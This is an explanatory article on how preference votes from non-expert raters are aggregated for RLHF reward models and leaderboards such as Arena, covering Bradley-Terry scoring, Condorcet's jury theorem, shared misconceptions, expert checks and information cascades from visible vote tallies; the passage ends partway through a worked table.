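# Aggregating non-expert preference feedback when raters see others' choices

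## What raters are asked, and what they can see of other raters' choices

Preference feedback records which outputs of an AI system people judged better than others. Developers use it to train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and both developers and outside organisations use it to rank finished models. The people who give this feedback are called raters, or "annotators" in much of the literature. Many raters lack expert knowledge of what they judge, and some see how other people voted before they vote. Whether their combined votes identify the better answer depends on what the raters know and how much each vote reflects that knowledge rather than earlier votes.

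Developers ask raters to compare answers because nobody can write down a formula for a good one. The intuition, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Comparisons also suit a crowd because raters can choose between two answers without a shared grading scale, which is hard to enforce across thousands of strangers.

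### How a comparison works

A pairwise comparison consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a rater's choice between them. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes this as (x, y₁, y₂, Z), where Z is 1 if the rater prefers the first answer and 0 if the second. The two answers usually appear side by side on screen. Some interfaces also accept a tie or ask how strong the preference is. One common scale has five points, from "A much better" to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used eight points, which leaves no midpoint for a tie. Anthropic and others reduced these grades to a plain choice before training, which discarded much of the detail.

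Some raters are paid to compare responses, following written instructions, through companies that sell data to AI developers. Others are users of the AI product itself. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) describes ChatGPT's comparison mode, which occasionally shows a user two responses to the same query and asks which one they prefer. Users often understand their own question better than a hired annotator would, but they don't have to read both responses, and the company can't practically check each choice.

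A vote also shows only that the rater preferred one answer to the other. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often incorrect. Both answers may be wrong, and the rater may have picked the clearer or less wrong one.

### From votes to scores

To turn choices into numbers, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a score r and derives the chance that a rater prefers A to B from the difference between the scores:

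$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If 60% of raters prefer A, the gap between the two scores is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90% share gives a gap of ln 9, or about 2.20. Only the gap affects the predicted votes, so scores of 0.41 and 0 predict the same votes as 10.41 and 10. Using the formula doesn't require believing that human values are really a single number. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a local approximation to a more complicated process of judgement.

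A reward model extends such scores to answers that nobody has voted on. Developers take a language model and alter its last layer so that it outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. They then run it on each comparison in the data, put the two scores into the formula, and compute a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the rater's vote. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. This procedure is logistic regression on score differences.

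In the 60% case, suppose a hundred votes on one pair split sixty for A and forty for B. The average loss is 0.693 with a gap of zero and reaches its minimum, 0.673, with a gap of 0.41. A gap of 2 overstates A's lead, and the forty votes for B raise the loss to 0.927. Fitting therefore moves the gap toward the value that reproduces the vote share, regardless of why the votes split that way. If A gets ninety of a hundred votes, the gap moves toward 2.20 whether ninety people each noticed that A was better or ten people did and eighty followed them.

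### From scores to a trained system, or to a league table

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train a language model. OpenAI established the standard recipe in 2022 with InstructGPT. Developers first train a language model on example answers so that it responds to questions. They then collect comparisons of its answers and fit a reward model to them. In the last stage, the language model writes many answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The reward model replaces the raters in this stage and scores more answers than any group of people could, but any mistake it learned from their votes affects every score it gives. In a variant called direct preference optimisation, developers skip the separate reward model and train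 the language model directly on the comparisons.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly reward answers that pass an automatic check, and AI systems make some of the comparisons that people used to make. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not public. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find that human judgement is still involved at every stage of the training that shapes a model's behaviour. One bottleneck they name is people's limited ability to verify work beyond their own expertise.

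The same kind of vote also ranks finished systems. The best-known case is Chatbot Arena, now Arena, a public website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, reported about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users in the site's first nine months or so, covering more than fifty models. They fitted the Bradley–Terry formula with one score per model instead of one per answer. Because the gaps between scores add up, the formula can predict results even for two models that have never been compared directly. If X beats Y 60% of the time and Y beats Z 60% of the time, the gap between X and Z is 0.81, and the formula predicts that X beats Z about 69% of the time.

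### What a rater knows

A non-expert rater lacks the knowledge to check an answer reliably. The term is relative to the question, so a physician is a non-expert when the answer is a mathematical proof. Non-experts are rarely completely ignorant. They may notice that an answer contradicts itself or remember a partly relevant fact. An uninformed rater is the extreme case and, when choosing alone, does no better than chance.

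An uninformed rater and a careless one can produce identical data. Liu and colleagues model a careless rater as one who reads properly on some comparisons and picks either answer with probability one half on the rest. Better instructions or a bonus might fix carelessness, but they would not help a rater who reads both answers carefully and still cannot tell which is right.

Private information is whatever a rater knows or notices about the answers apart from what other raters chose. It need not be secret or true. For example, a rater who remembers the wrong date for a battle has private information that favors the wrong answer.

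Raters' votes are independent if, given the facts about the two answers, knowing how one rater voted doesn't help predict how another will vote. If two raters are each right 60% of the time and vote independently, both are right in 36% of cases, both are wrong in 16%, and they disagree in 48%. If the second rater instead copies the first, both are right in 60% of cases and both are wrong in 40%. Each rater's accuracy is still 60%, but the second vote adds no information about which answer is better.

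Blind votes, which raters cast before seeing anything about others' choices, prevent copying but don't guarantee independence, because raters can share biases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, gives the example of a labeller who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. If most raters do this, a confident error will get most of their votes. Lambert lists other shared biases, including a preference for long answers and a tendency to judge an answer by its opening lines.

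### What a rater can see of other votes

A visible count is any summary of others' choices that a rater can see. If ten people have judged answers A and B and seven chose A, an eleventh rater might see that result in any of several forms, each of which leaves something out.

| Form | What the eleventh rater sees | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tally | 7 for A, 3 for B | The order of the votes, and the reasons for them |
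| Percentage | 70% chose A | Also the number of voters |
| Average score | A 3.9 out of 5, B 3.1 | The spread of opinion, and often the number of voters |
| Ranking | A first, B second | The margin, and often the number of voters |

(The average scores are invented, since they require raters to have graded the answers as well as chosen between them.) These displays omit details that matter to anyone trying to learn from them. Seventy per cent may mean seven people out of ten or seven hundred out of a thousand. An average of 3 may come from ten raters who all gave a 3, or from five who gave a 1 and five who gave a 5. A ranking looks the same whether the top answer leads by one vote or by a wide margin. Raters can also see a ranking without any numbers, when a page lists the most popular answer first.

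If the eleventh rater sees the votes in order and knows what each earlier rater could see, they can reason about which votes carried new information. The first vote cannot have been a copy, and a vote for B after five straight votes for A probably came from someone who had noticed something. The tally of seven to three doesn't show which votes these were.

Reasons give a rater different information from counts. A rater can check a claim such as "B has the wrong year", and it may change what they know about the answers themselves. A count shows only that, say, seven people preferred A, so the rater has to guess why. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also separates the two in its research agenda. AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists pooling several raters' responses and having raters discuss before they vote as separate open questions.

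*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of Arena votes, calls the votes blind because voters learn which models they compared only after voting. This keeps a model's reputation from influencing the choice. Hiding the models' names does not hide other people's choices, however, and a rater could judge two anonymous answers with a large vote tally printed underneath.

### Two answers and a 60% chance

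In a simple example, a prompt has two answers, A and B, and A is better. The raters don't know this, but each of them, judging alone, would pick A with probability 0.6, and their private information is independent. In a hundred blind votes, A would get about 60, giving a Bradley–Terry gap of about 0.41. If raters can see a running tally, A's share of the votes may differ from 60%, because 0.6 is only the probability that a rater would pick A without seeing the tally.

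A 60% share can arise in more than one way. Cai and Li write the chance that a user prefers the first answer as ½ + η(p − ½), where p is the share of fully attentive people who would prefer it and η, between 0 and 1, is the user's attentiveness. The result is 0.6 when η = 1 and p = 0.6, and also when η = 0.2 and p = 1. So a crowd in which everybody has a faint idea of the answer produces the same split as a crowd in which one in five people know the answer and the rest guess at random, and counting the votes on a single comparison cannot distinguish the two. The example here assumes the first kind of crowd, in which all raters are alike and each is right 60% of the time.

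### Accurate by what standard

Calling raters "right 60% of the time" assumes that one answer is better regardless of how they vote. Much of the work on preference data does not assume this. Liu and colleagues treat the 60% as the share of a whole population that prefers A, and one rater's label as a random draw from that population. They hold that there is typically no "true label", because annotators may legitimately differ. On this reading, the forty who chose B made no mistake, and the votes can be wrong only if they misrepresent what people prefer. This does happen, and *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook, lists fatigue and habit among the reasons.

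AISI assumes instead that outputs have a quality that someone could in theory know, even if it is not immediately apparent, and that raters have less expertise than the model they judge. It gives the example of code, which either runs or doesn't, even though a person reading it may be unable to tell which.

The two-answer example needs AISI's assumption. If "better" meant "chosen by most raters", every majority would be right by definition, even one made up of ten people with an opinion and eighty who copied them. The standard has to come from something other than the votes, such as a test the code passes or fails, a source that confirms the date, or a judge with more knowledge and time.

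Chiang and colleagues tried the last of these. They took 160 Arena comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, and one of two weaker models. They asked graduate students to judge the answers again without knowing which model wrote which, and to spend three to five minutes per comparison checking facts with a search engine. The crowd's votes agreed with these experts' 72.8% to 83.1% of the time, depending on the expert and the pair of models. But the experts gave GPT-4-Turbo a win rate of 82% to 89%, so always picking GPT-4-Turbo might have matched them at least as often as the crowd did, depending on how one counts ties. The experts agreed with each other in 79.4% of comparisons in one set and 89.8% in the other, and Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the experts' disagreement to prompts with no single correct answer.

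## Judging whether non-expert raters can know the answer

Before asking whether raters will copy one another, a developer has to ask whether their votes could identify the better answer even if nobody copied. That depends on what the raters are judging, which may be whether a date is correct, which tone most users would like, or whether a chatbot should take sides in a political dispute.

### What the votes are for

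In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) separates three roles that raters can play. In the extension model, raters try to judge as the developer would. In the evidence model, their votes are evidence about something that doesn't depend on the developer's opinion. This may be a fact, such as the safe dose of a drug, or a community's views, such as whether it finds a word offensive. In the authority model, raters settle the matter because they represent the public, much as a legislature does, and the developer has reason to comply even when it disagrees.

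A question with a checkable answer calls for evidence about facts, and a question about what a population prefers calls for evidence about its preferences. It is harder to judge what a population ought to prefer. Coyne argues that votes can't be evidence of the right answer when reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard settles the matter. In those cases, either the developer decides and raters apply its judgement on its behalf, or a representative group decides. Coyne would let a representative group decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. The election has a factual winner, but whether to decline is a question of democratic legitimacy. Someone who believes in moral facts could still treat votes as evidence about them, though nobody has an answer key to check the raters against.

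The choice of model changes who should vote and what a developer should record when a hundred votes split sixty to forty:

| Role of the votes | Who should vote | How to check them | What to record from a 60–40 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Against the developer's own labels | A, unless the developer disagrees |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement between raters, according to Coyne | A |
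| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample | Neither agreement nor an answer key is suitable | 60% prefer A |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Neither agreement nor an answer key is suitable | A under majority rule, though fairness may call for another rule |

Developers have used more than one of these models without always saying which. Coyne places OpenAI's InstructGPT under the extension model, because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences and screened out most applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's early work fits the evidence model better, since it let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. With an instruction such as "choose the more helpful answer", raters have to guess which role they have. Coyne proposes splitting the task, so that one set of raters might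 judge factual accuracy and another tone.

Ordinary preference data mixes these questions heavily. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting cases where they had only slight preferences. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Differences over length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in an answer contributed to 14% and 24%. Most of these disputes were about taste or what an unclear prompt meant, so an answer key would not have resolved them. But the samples contained only pairs on which raters disagreed, so a factual error that every rater missed would not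 have appeared in them.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

For questions of fact, the usual argument for a large crowd goes back to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, divides the theorem into two claims. The first is that a group deciding by majority vote is more reliable than any one of its members, and a larger group is more reliable than a smaller one. The second is that as the group grows without limit, the probability that its majority is right approaches 1.

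Both claims need assumptions, which Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, sets out. There are exactly two options, one of them correct, and each voter picks one. Every voter has the same chance p of being right, and p is above one half. The votes are independent. For an odd number of raters n, the probability that the majority is right is then

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

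Each term is the probability that exactly k raters are right, and the sum runs over every k that makes a majority. For the two-answer example, in which each rater is right 60% of the time, and for a harder question on which each is right only 45% of the time, the formula gives:

| Raters | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
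| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 5 | 68% | 41% |
| 25 | 85% | 31% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

The expected share of correct votes stays at 60% however many people vote, but the random variation around it shrinks. With 101 raters, the standard deviation of the share is about 4.9 percentage points, so a wrong majority requires a share about two standard deviations below 60%. If the expected share is 45% instead, adding votes makes a wrong majority more likely.

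The table also shows that the majority's accuracy improves slowly as weak raters are added. MultiPref has four votes per pair and HelpSteer2 has three to five. If five raters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time, far below the 98% that makes the theorem attractive.

Later work relaxed the assumptions that raters are equally accurate and perfectly independent. Karge cites a 1989 proof that the limit still holds if raters' average accuracy exceeds one half. Pivato shows that the majority still converges on the right answer if the average covariance between voters, a measure of how much their errors move together, becomes small as the group grows. Adding more raters who share a source of error doesn't by itself meet that condition.

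### Why a shared misconception survives any number of raters

The 60% in the theorem is a rater's chance of being right on one particular question. Tests of raters usually measure average accuracy over many questions, which can hide questions that most raters get wrong. Suppose each rater has a 65% chance of being right on each of four-fifths of the questions, and a 40% chance on each of the rest, where a common misconception misleads them. Their average accuracy is still 60%. A majority vote of 101 raters is right on nearly all of the easier questions and about 2% of the misleading ones, or 80% overall, and adding another thousand raters doesn't raise that figure.

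The raters in this example held the same false belief before they voted. They didn't copy each other, and their votes on each question were independent, so blind voting can't fix the error.

A shared source of information has a similar effect. Pivato describes a result by Franz Dietrich and Christian List that if all voters draw on a small set of unreliable sources, even a very large group can't be more reliable than those sources. If every rater checks dates on one website, and the website is right about 90% of them, the crowd will be wrong about the other 10%. This is a problem for using agreement between raters to validate factual judgements, since raters may agree only because they read the same page and share its mistakes.

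Readability was a misleading cue for participants in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), who compared a human text with an AI text and tried to say which was which. They found the human text more readable in only about 30% of pairs, but tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. This tendency was weaker among participants who learned after each attempt whether they had been right. Without that feedback, a larger group with the same assumption would only have repeated the error more reliably.

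### Raters who have no settled view

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people may not know the answer even when asked about their own preferences. They draw on survey research since the 1960s, which found that many people answer political questions without having an opinion and give a different answer when asked again. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish them from preferences that people form on the spot, which may depend on wording or on whatever comes to mind first.

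They propose testing raters by having them judge the same item twice, judge two wordings of the same request, or see the same two answers in reverse order. Large differences between a rater's judgements suggest that the rating doesn't reflect a stable view. They also propose comparing a rater's judgements across items that concern the same value.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied tests of this kind to two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts for harm from 0 to 100. The researchers checked how often the same person scored two similar items at least 15 points apart. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. A robustness check over about 44,000 PRISM pairs gives 55%, so the PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs are counted.

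One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. Among 44 inconsistent PRISM cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical, the researchers classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Because this sample includes only inconsistent cases, it doesn't show that more than half of all ratings are non-attitudes.

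Non-attitudes do limited damage if they are pure guesses, because adding raters can make up for them. If one rater in five knows the answer and the rest guess, the majority of 101 raters is still right about 98% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues claim that inconsistent raters lean in one direction, which would be more serious. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The researchers report that for 18.6% of prompts, removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

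This filter measured consistency across different prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, rather than across repeated items. For each rater, the researchers divided the variation in scores within a theme by the variation expected from a random selection of that rater's scores, and they treated a low ratio as consistent. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in severity. A careful rater who gives a mild privacy question 10 and a stalking request 95 may look inconsistent, while one who gives every privacy prompt 90 looks reliable. The filter may therefore remove some people for noticing differences in severity, which could explain part of the 13-point gap.

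The reversals also don't show which verdict was right, because PluriHarms has no independent standard of harm. They show only that the result depends on whose votes count. In a simulation that drew five raters at a time, using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Dropping half the raters at random would probably change some verdicts too, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many. They leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. Their evidence supports checking whether raters can repeat their own judgements, but it doesn't establish that consistent raters are correct, since a person with a firm misconception will also be very consistent.

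### Experts and non-experts on the same items

Comparing non-experts with experts on the same AI outputs is a more direct test. The results vary greatly by domain.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people whether a human or an AI wrote an article, which is a question with a definite answer. Four people who rarely or never used AI for writing judged 60 articles, half of them AI-written. They were right about 52% of the time, yet rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5. Five people who often used AI for writing were individually right about 94% of the time on the same articles, and their majority vote was right on all 60. Across 300 articles, including some that the researchers had disguised, their majority vote was wrong once. When one of the five began to misjudge nearly all the articles by a newer model, the other four were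 still enough for a correct majority.

The non-experts relied on some of the same wrong cues, such as treating any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. Even if their errors had been independent, a majority vote of 101 people who are each right 52% of the time would be right only about two-thirds of the time. The study is small, with nine annotators, and Russell and colleagues recruited four of the five experts because they resembled an early top performer. The models also date from 2024, and skill at recognising their writing patterns may not carry over to current models.

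In creative writing, the gap depends on how developers prepared the AI. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 readers from graduate writing programmes and 516 general readers with college educations to compare short passages by humans and AI systems without knowing who wrote them. Both were imitating well-known authors. Some AI passages came from ordinary models that had received instructions and examples. Others came from versions of ChatGPT that the researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on one author's complete works. Converting the study's odds ratios into shares gives:

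| Readers judged | AI's share among general readers | AI's share among trained readers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, AI with instructions only | 57% | 27% |
| Faithfulness to the author's style, AI with instructions only | 51% | 29% |
| Writing quality, fine-tuned AI | 70% | 58% |
| Faithfulness to the author's style, fine-tuned AI | 80% | 74% |

With the ordinary models, a growing crowd of general readers would pick the AI passages for quality with increasing confidence, while a large panel of trained readers would pick the human ones. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier studies with a similar split, though each used different texts. Calling the general readers wrong would assume that literary quality is a matter of fact and that writing graduates are the authority on it. Chakrabarty and colleagues also drew their trained readers from the people who wrote the human passages,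 although nobody judged their own work. Whether a passage is faithful to an author's style is closer to a factual question. On that question, the general readers split almost evenly while the trained readers strongly favoured the human imitations, which suggests that many general readers couldn't see a difference that trained readers could.

Non-experts do much better when they can look things up. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on misinformation, found that crowdworkers often agreed with professional fact-checkers about whether public statements were true, and that combining the workers' judgements improved them further. The workers searched for evidence and consulted several sources. They weren't rating AI outputs, but many factual claims in a chatbot's answer are similar to the statements they checked.

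Experts are also an imperfect standard. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional-support responses by AI systems. They agreed more on whether a response soothed the user (0.80) than on whether it endorsed the user's view (0.40), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), several groups classified the same 20 texts, which were not AI outputs. Experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts that AI models classified alike, but 60% of the time on texts that the models classified differently. Non-experts' agreement fell similarly. Developers most want an expert's answer on hard items, but on those items one expert's opinion may not be worth much more than another's.

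### Deciding which items go to experts

A developer can test a crowd before paying for thousands of votes. The developer first separates questions of fact from questions of taste and policy, because only factual questions have answers that experts can check. The developer then groups the factual items by type, such as dates, arithmetic, working code or medical advice, and draws perhaps fifty from each group at random. Choosing only the items on which raters disagree would miss the misconceptions they share, although it would save money.

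At least two experts should judge this sample separately, with time to check sources and without seeing the crowd's votes. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, recommend measuring how often the experts agree before using their labels as a baseline. In two early OpenAI projects on summarising text, researchers agreed only 60% and 73% of the time. Agreement rose to 95% after discussion in one project, but Hagendorff and Fabi warn that people often conform in discussions. If experts can't agree on a type of item, the developer has no answer key for it and should clarify the question or mark the items as disputed.

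Next, non-experts vote blind on the same sample. For each type, the developer should calculate how often individual raters are right and how often their majority is right. If individuals are right 60% of the time, and votes are independent on equally difficult questions, the majority of 101 raters should be right on about 98% of questions. A result near 80% suggests that raters share a misconception about some of the questions, which more votes won't correct. In practice, a test would use fewer raters and compare their majority's accuracy with what the same calculation predicts for that number.

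Fifty items give only a rough estimate of the majority's accuracy. If the majority is right on 45 of them, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. For high-stakes items, it is safer to use the lower figure.

The choice between crowd and experts then becomes a matter of cost. Let q_E and q_C be the accuracy of the experts and of the crowd's majority on that type of item, c_E and c_C their cost per item, and L the cost of a wrong label. Sending the item to experts is worthwhile when

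$$(q_E - q_C)\,L > c_E - c_C$$

Suppose experts are right 95% of the time, the crowd is right 80% of the time, and an expert judgement costs $20 more than a crowd judgement. Experts are then worth the money if a wrong label costs more than about $133. Crowds can be expensive too. At 50 cents a vote, the price Ghafouri and colleagues use in a costing example, 101 votes cost about $50.

Before turning to experts, a developer can try cheaper ways to improve the crowd's ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, at least twenty items apart, to identify people who answer at random. Hagendorff and Fabi suggest, but didn't test, giving raters an AI model that explains technical terms or points out flaws, then checking whether their ratings move closer to the experts'.

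Karge proposes that raters abstain when they are unlikely to be right. Each rater first answers practice questions with feedback, keeps a running estimate of their own accuracy, and votes only if the chance that they are better than a coin toss exceeds a set threshold. A rater who starts with no view of their accuracy and gets three right and two wrong can put that chance at about 65%. Feedback matters because the non-experts in Russell and colleagues' study were confident without being accurate. Karge tested the idea only in simulations and assumed independent raters, so it still needs the expert-checked sample. Methods that estimate each rater's skill from the votes alone also need that sample, because they will rate a person who shares the majority's misconception as skilled.

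The estimates also may not hold for the next version of a system. General and trained readers disagreed about which writing was better when the AI had only been given instructions, but agreed after it was fine-tuned. Raters can also become less accurate as developers train a system to please them. Developers should therefore draw a new sample whenever the system changes substantially, and send a type of item back to experts if the crowd no longer meets the standard for it.

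## Predicting what a visible count does to later votes

When raters can see a count, their votes depend on what they infer from it as well as on what they notice about the answers. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, independently showed that people who make this inference correctly can still all settle on the wrong option.

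Their argument applies directly to the two-answer example. Raters vote one at a time, and each sees all the earlier votes but not the reasons for them. Every rater wants to be right and knows that the others, judging alone, would each be right 60% of the time. Before looking at the answers, raters consider A and B equally likely to be better.

### How a cascade starts

Private information that favours A is 1.5 times as likely to occur when A is better as when B is better, because 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. It therefore multiplies the odds on A by 1.5, and information that favours B divides them by 1.5. If the earlier votes revealed d more pieces of information for A than for B, a rater's odds on A are

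$$\frac{P(A \text{ is better})}{P(B \text{ is better})} = 1.5^{\,d+s}$$

where s is +1 if the rater's own information favours A and −1 if it favours B.

The first rater sees no earlier votes and so votes on private information. Suppose that vote is for A. If the second rater's private information also favours A, the second vote is for A too. If it favours B, the two pieces of information cancel out, and the second vote depends on how raters break ties. We assume for now that undecided raters follow their own information, so the second vote also reveals the second rater's private information.

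Suppose that both votes were for A and the third rater's information favours B. The odds on A are 1.5² / 1.5 = 1.5, so A is better with probability 60%. The third rater sensibly votes for A, and would have done the same with information favouring A. The fourth rater can work this out and learns nothing from the third vote, so is in the same position as the third and also votes for A. The same holds for every later rater. This is an information cascade, which Bikhchandani and colleagues define as a state in which a person's action doesn't depend on their private information.

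If the first two votes split, they cancel, and the third rater is in the first rater's position. The votes therefore come in pairs. Each pair starts a cascade on A with probability 0.36, starts one on B with probability 0.16, and leaves matters even with probability 0.48. The chance that the crowd eventually settles on A is

$$\frac{0.36}{0.36+0.16} \approx 69\%$$

Adding raters doesn't change this figure, because a cascade has a 97% chance of starting by the tenth vote, and on average fewer than four votes provide any information before it starts. Ten thousand raters who see a running tally are about as reliable as five who vote without seeing one.

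### Ties, and the cost of copying

Banerjee has undecided raters follow their own information, a rule chosen because it minimizes herding. Bikhchandani and colleagues have them toss a coin instead. A second rater whose information conflicts with the first vote then copies that vote half the time, so two votes for A are weaker evidence than under Banerjee's rule. A third rater whose information points against A still finds A slightly more likely, at odds of about 1.14 to 1, and copies. Each pair of votes now starts a correct cascade with probability 0.48 and a wrong one with probability 0.28, so the crowd ends up right about 63% of the time.

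| Each rater right when judging alone | Crowd right if undecided raters follow their own information | Crowd right if undecided raters toss a coin | Majority of 101 blind votes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 60% | 57% | 84% |
| 60% | 69% | 63% | 98% |
| 70% | 84% | 75% | Over 99.9% |
| 80% | 94% | 86% | Over 99.9% |

Copying still makes sense for the person who does it. In the 60% case, a late rater who can see the tally is right 69% of the time instead of 60%, even though the majority's verdict becomes much less accurate. A developer who measured only how often individual raters were right could conclude that showing the tally helped. Banerjee calls the harm that each copier does to later voters a herd externality. He shows that people who didn't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing any choices. If the first 25 raters voted without seeing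 the tally, their majority would be right 85% of the time, and everyone after them could do at least that well by following it.

When most raters have been misled, however, the sequential crowd is right more often than the blind majority. Suppose a common misconception leaves each rater right only 45% of the time, though all of them believe they are right 60% of the time. A majority of 101 blind votes is then right 16% of the time and the sequential crowd 40%, both too low to be useful to a developer. The sequential crowd does better because a cascade stops it from accumulating more of the misleading information.

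A slight shared expectation can do more harm than the choice of tie rule. In Banerjee's example, 100 people choose between two restaurants, and all of them think beforehand that A has a 51% chance of being better. Ninety-nine have private information favouring B, but the one whose information favours A chooses first. The second person's information cancels the first person's, so the second person falls back on the shared expectation and chooses A, and everyone after that chooses A too.

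Raters might expect the answer on the left of the screen to be better, or the one written in a style they associate with a good model. A lead of one vote is then enough to start a cascade on the answer they favor, while the other answer still needs a lead of two. If the expectation is correct, the crowd in the 60% example is right 79% of the time. If it is mistaken, the crowd is right only 47% of the time, which is worse than one rater judging alone.

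### Raters who can overturn the count

A cascade looks much stronger than it is. If a hundred raters have all chosen A, the last ninety-eight have added no information, and the chance that A is better is still 69%. Bikhchandani and colleagues emphasise how fragile this makes a cascade. If someone publishes one new piece of evidence for B, no more reliable than an ordinary rater's information, the net evidence for A falls from two pieces to one. The next rater whose information favours B is then undecided again and votes for B. Bikhchandani and colleagues also compare people who see others' private information with people who see only others' actions. Both groups make the same choices until a cascade begins. After that, those who see the information keep learning, and a long enough run of contrary evidence changes their minds.

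A better-informed rater can also break a cascade. Against odds of 2.25 to 1, anyone who is right more than 69% of the time when judging alone should vote on private information whatever the tally. In 2000, Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen studied when a crowd can escape every wrong cascade. *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (Zhao, 2026) gives the condition usually associated with their work. Let L be the chance of noticing a given thing if A is better, divided by the chance of noticing it if B is better. The crowd learns the answer in the long run if L can be arbitrarily large and arbitrarily close to zero. This means that however lopsided the votes become, there is still some chance that the next rater has evidence strong enough to outweigh them. In the 60% example, L is always either 1.5 or 0.67, so a lead of two votes outweighs anything a rater could notice.

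Few real crowds meet the condition exactly, but weaker versions of it still help. Suppose a small share of raters can run the code or look up the date and are right 95% of the time (odds of 19 to 1). They will keep voting on their own evidence until the earlier votes imply odds of at least about 19 to 1 for one answer. A crowd that reasons correctly therefore keeps learning at least until it has about a 95% chance of being right.

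This may take a long time if only one rater in a thousand is that well informed. The guarantee also applies only to the votes of late raters, not to the running total. If two hundred raters have copied a mistake before an expert corrects it, about two hundred more must vote the other way before the totals are even. Later raters must also be able to recognise the expert's vote, which may be impossible if they see only the totals.

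### What raters lose when they see only totals

In the two-answer example with equally informed raters, hiding the order of the votes loses no information about which answer is better. If undecided raters follow their own information, copying begins as soon as one answer leads by two. With a tally of seven for A and three for B, the votes must therefore have been level at three each before two more votes for A started a cascade. Whatever the order of the first six votes, the tally carries two net pieces of information for A.

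A percentage is less useful without the number of voters. If 67% of votes are for A, the tally could be two to one, and a rater whose own information favors B is undecided and votes for B. But if the tally is four to two, the same rater should copy the majority and vote for A.

The order of votes matters when some raters know much more than others. Callander and Hörner (2009), in *The wisdom of the minority*, find that a person who sees only totals may do best to ignore their own information and follow the less popular option. This is true only if people differ enough in how well informed they are and not too many of them are well informed.

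Three votes are enough to see how this can happen. Suppose one rater in five knows the answer. The rest know nothing, so they copy whichever answer leads and guess if there is no leader. Suppose also that A is better and each rater sees the totals so far. If the first vote is for A, informed raters agree with it, uninformed raters copy it, and the result after three votes is three to nil. A two-to-one result can therefore arise only if the first rater guessed wrongly and an informed rater then contradicted the guess:

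| Order of votes | Probability | Which side is right |
|---|---|---|
| B, A, A | 4.8% | The majority |
| B, A, B | 3.2% | The minority |
| B, B, A | 6.4% | The minority |

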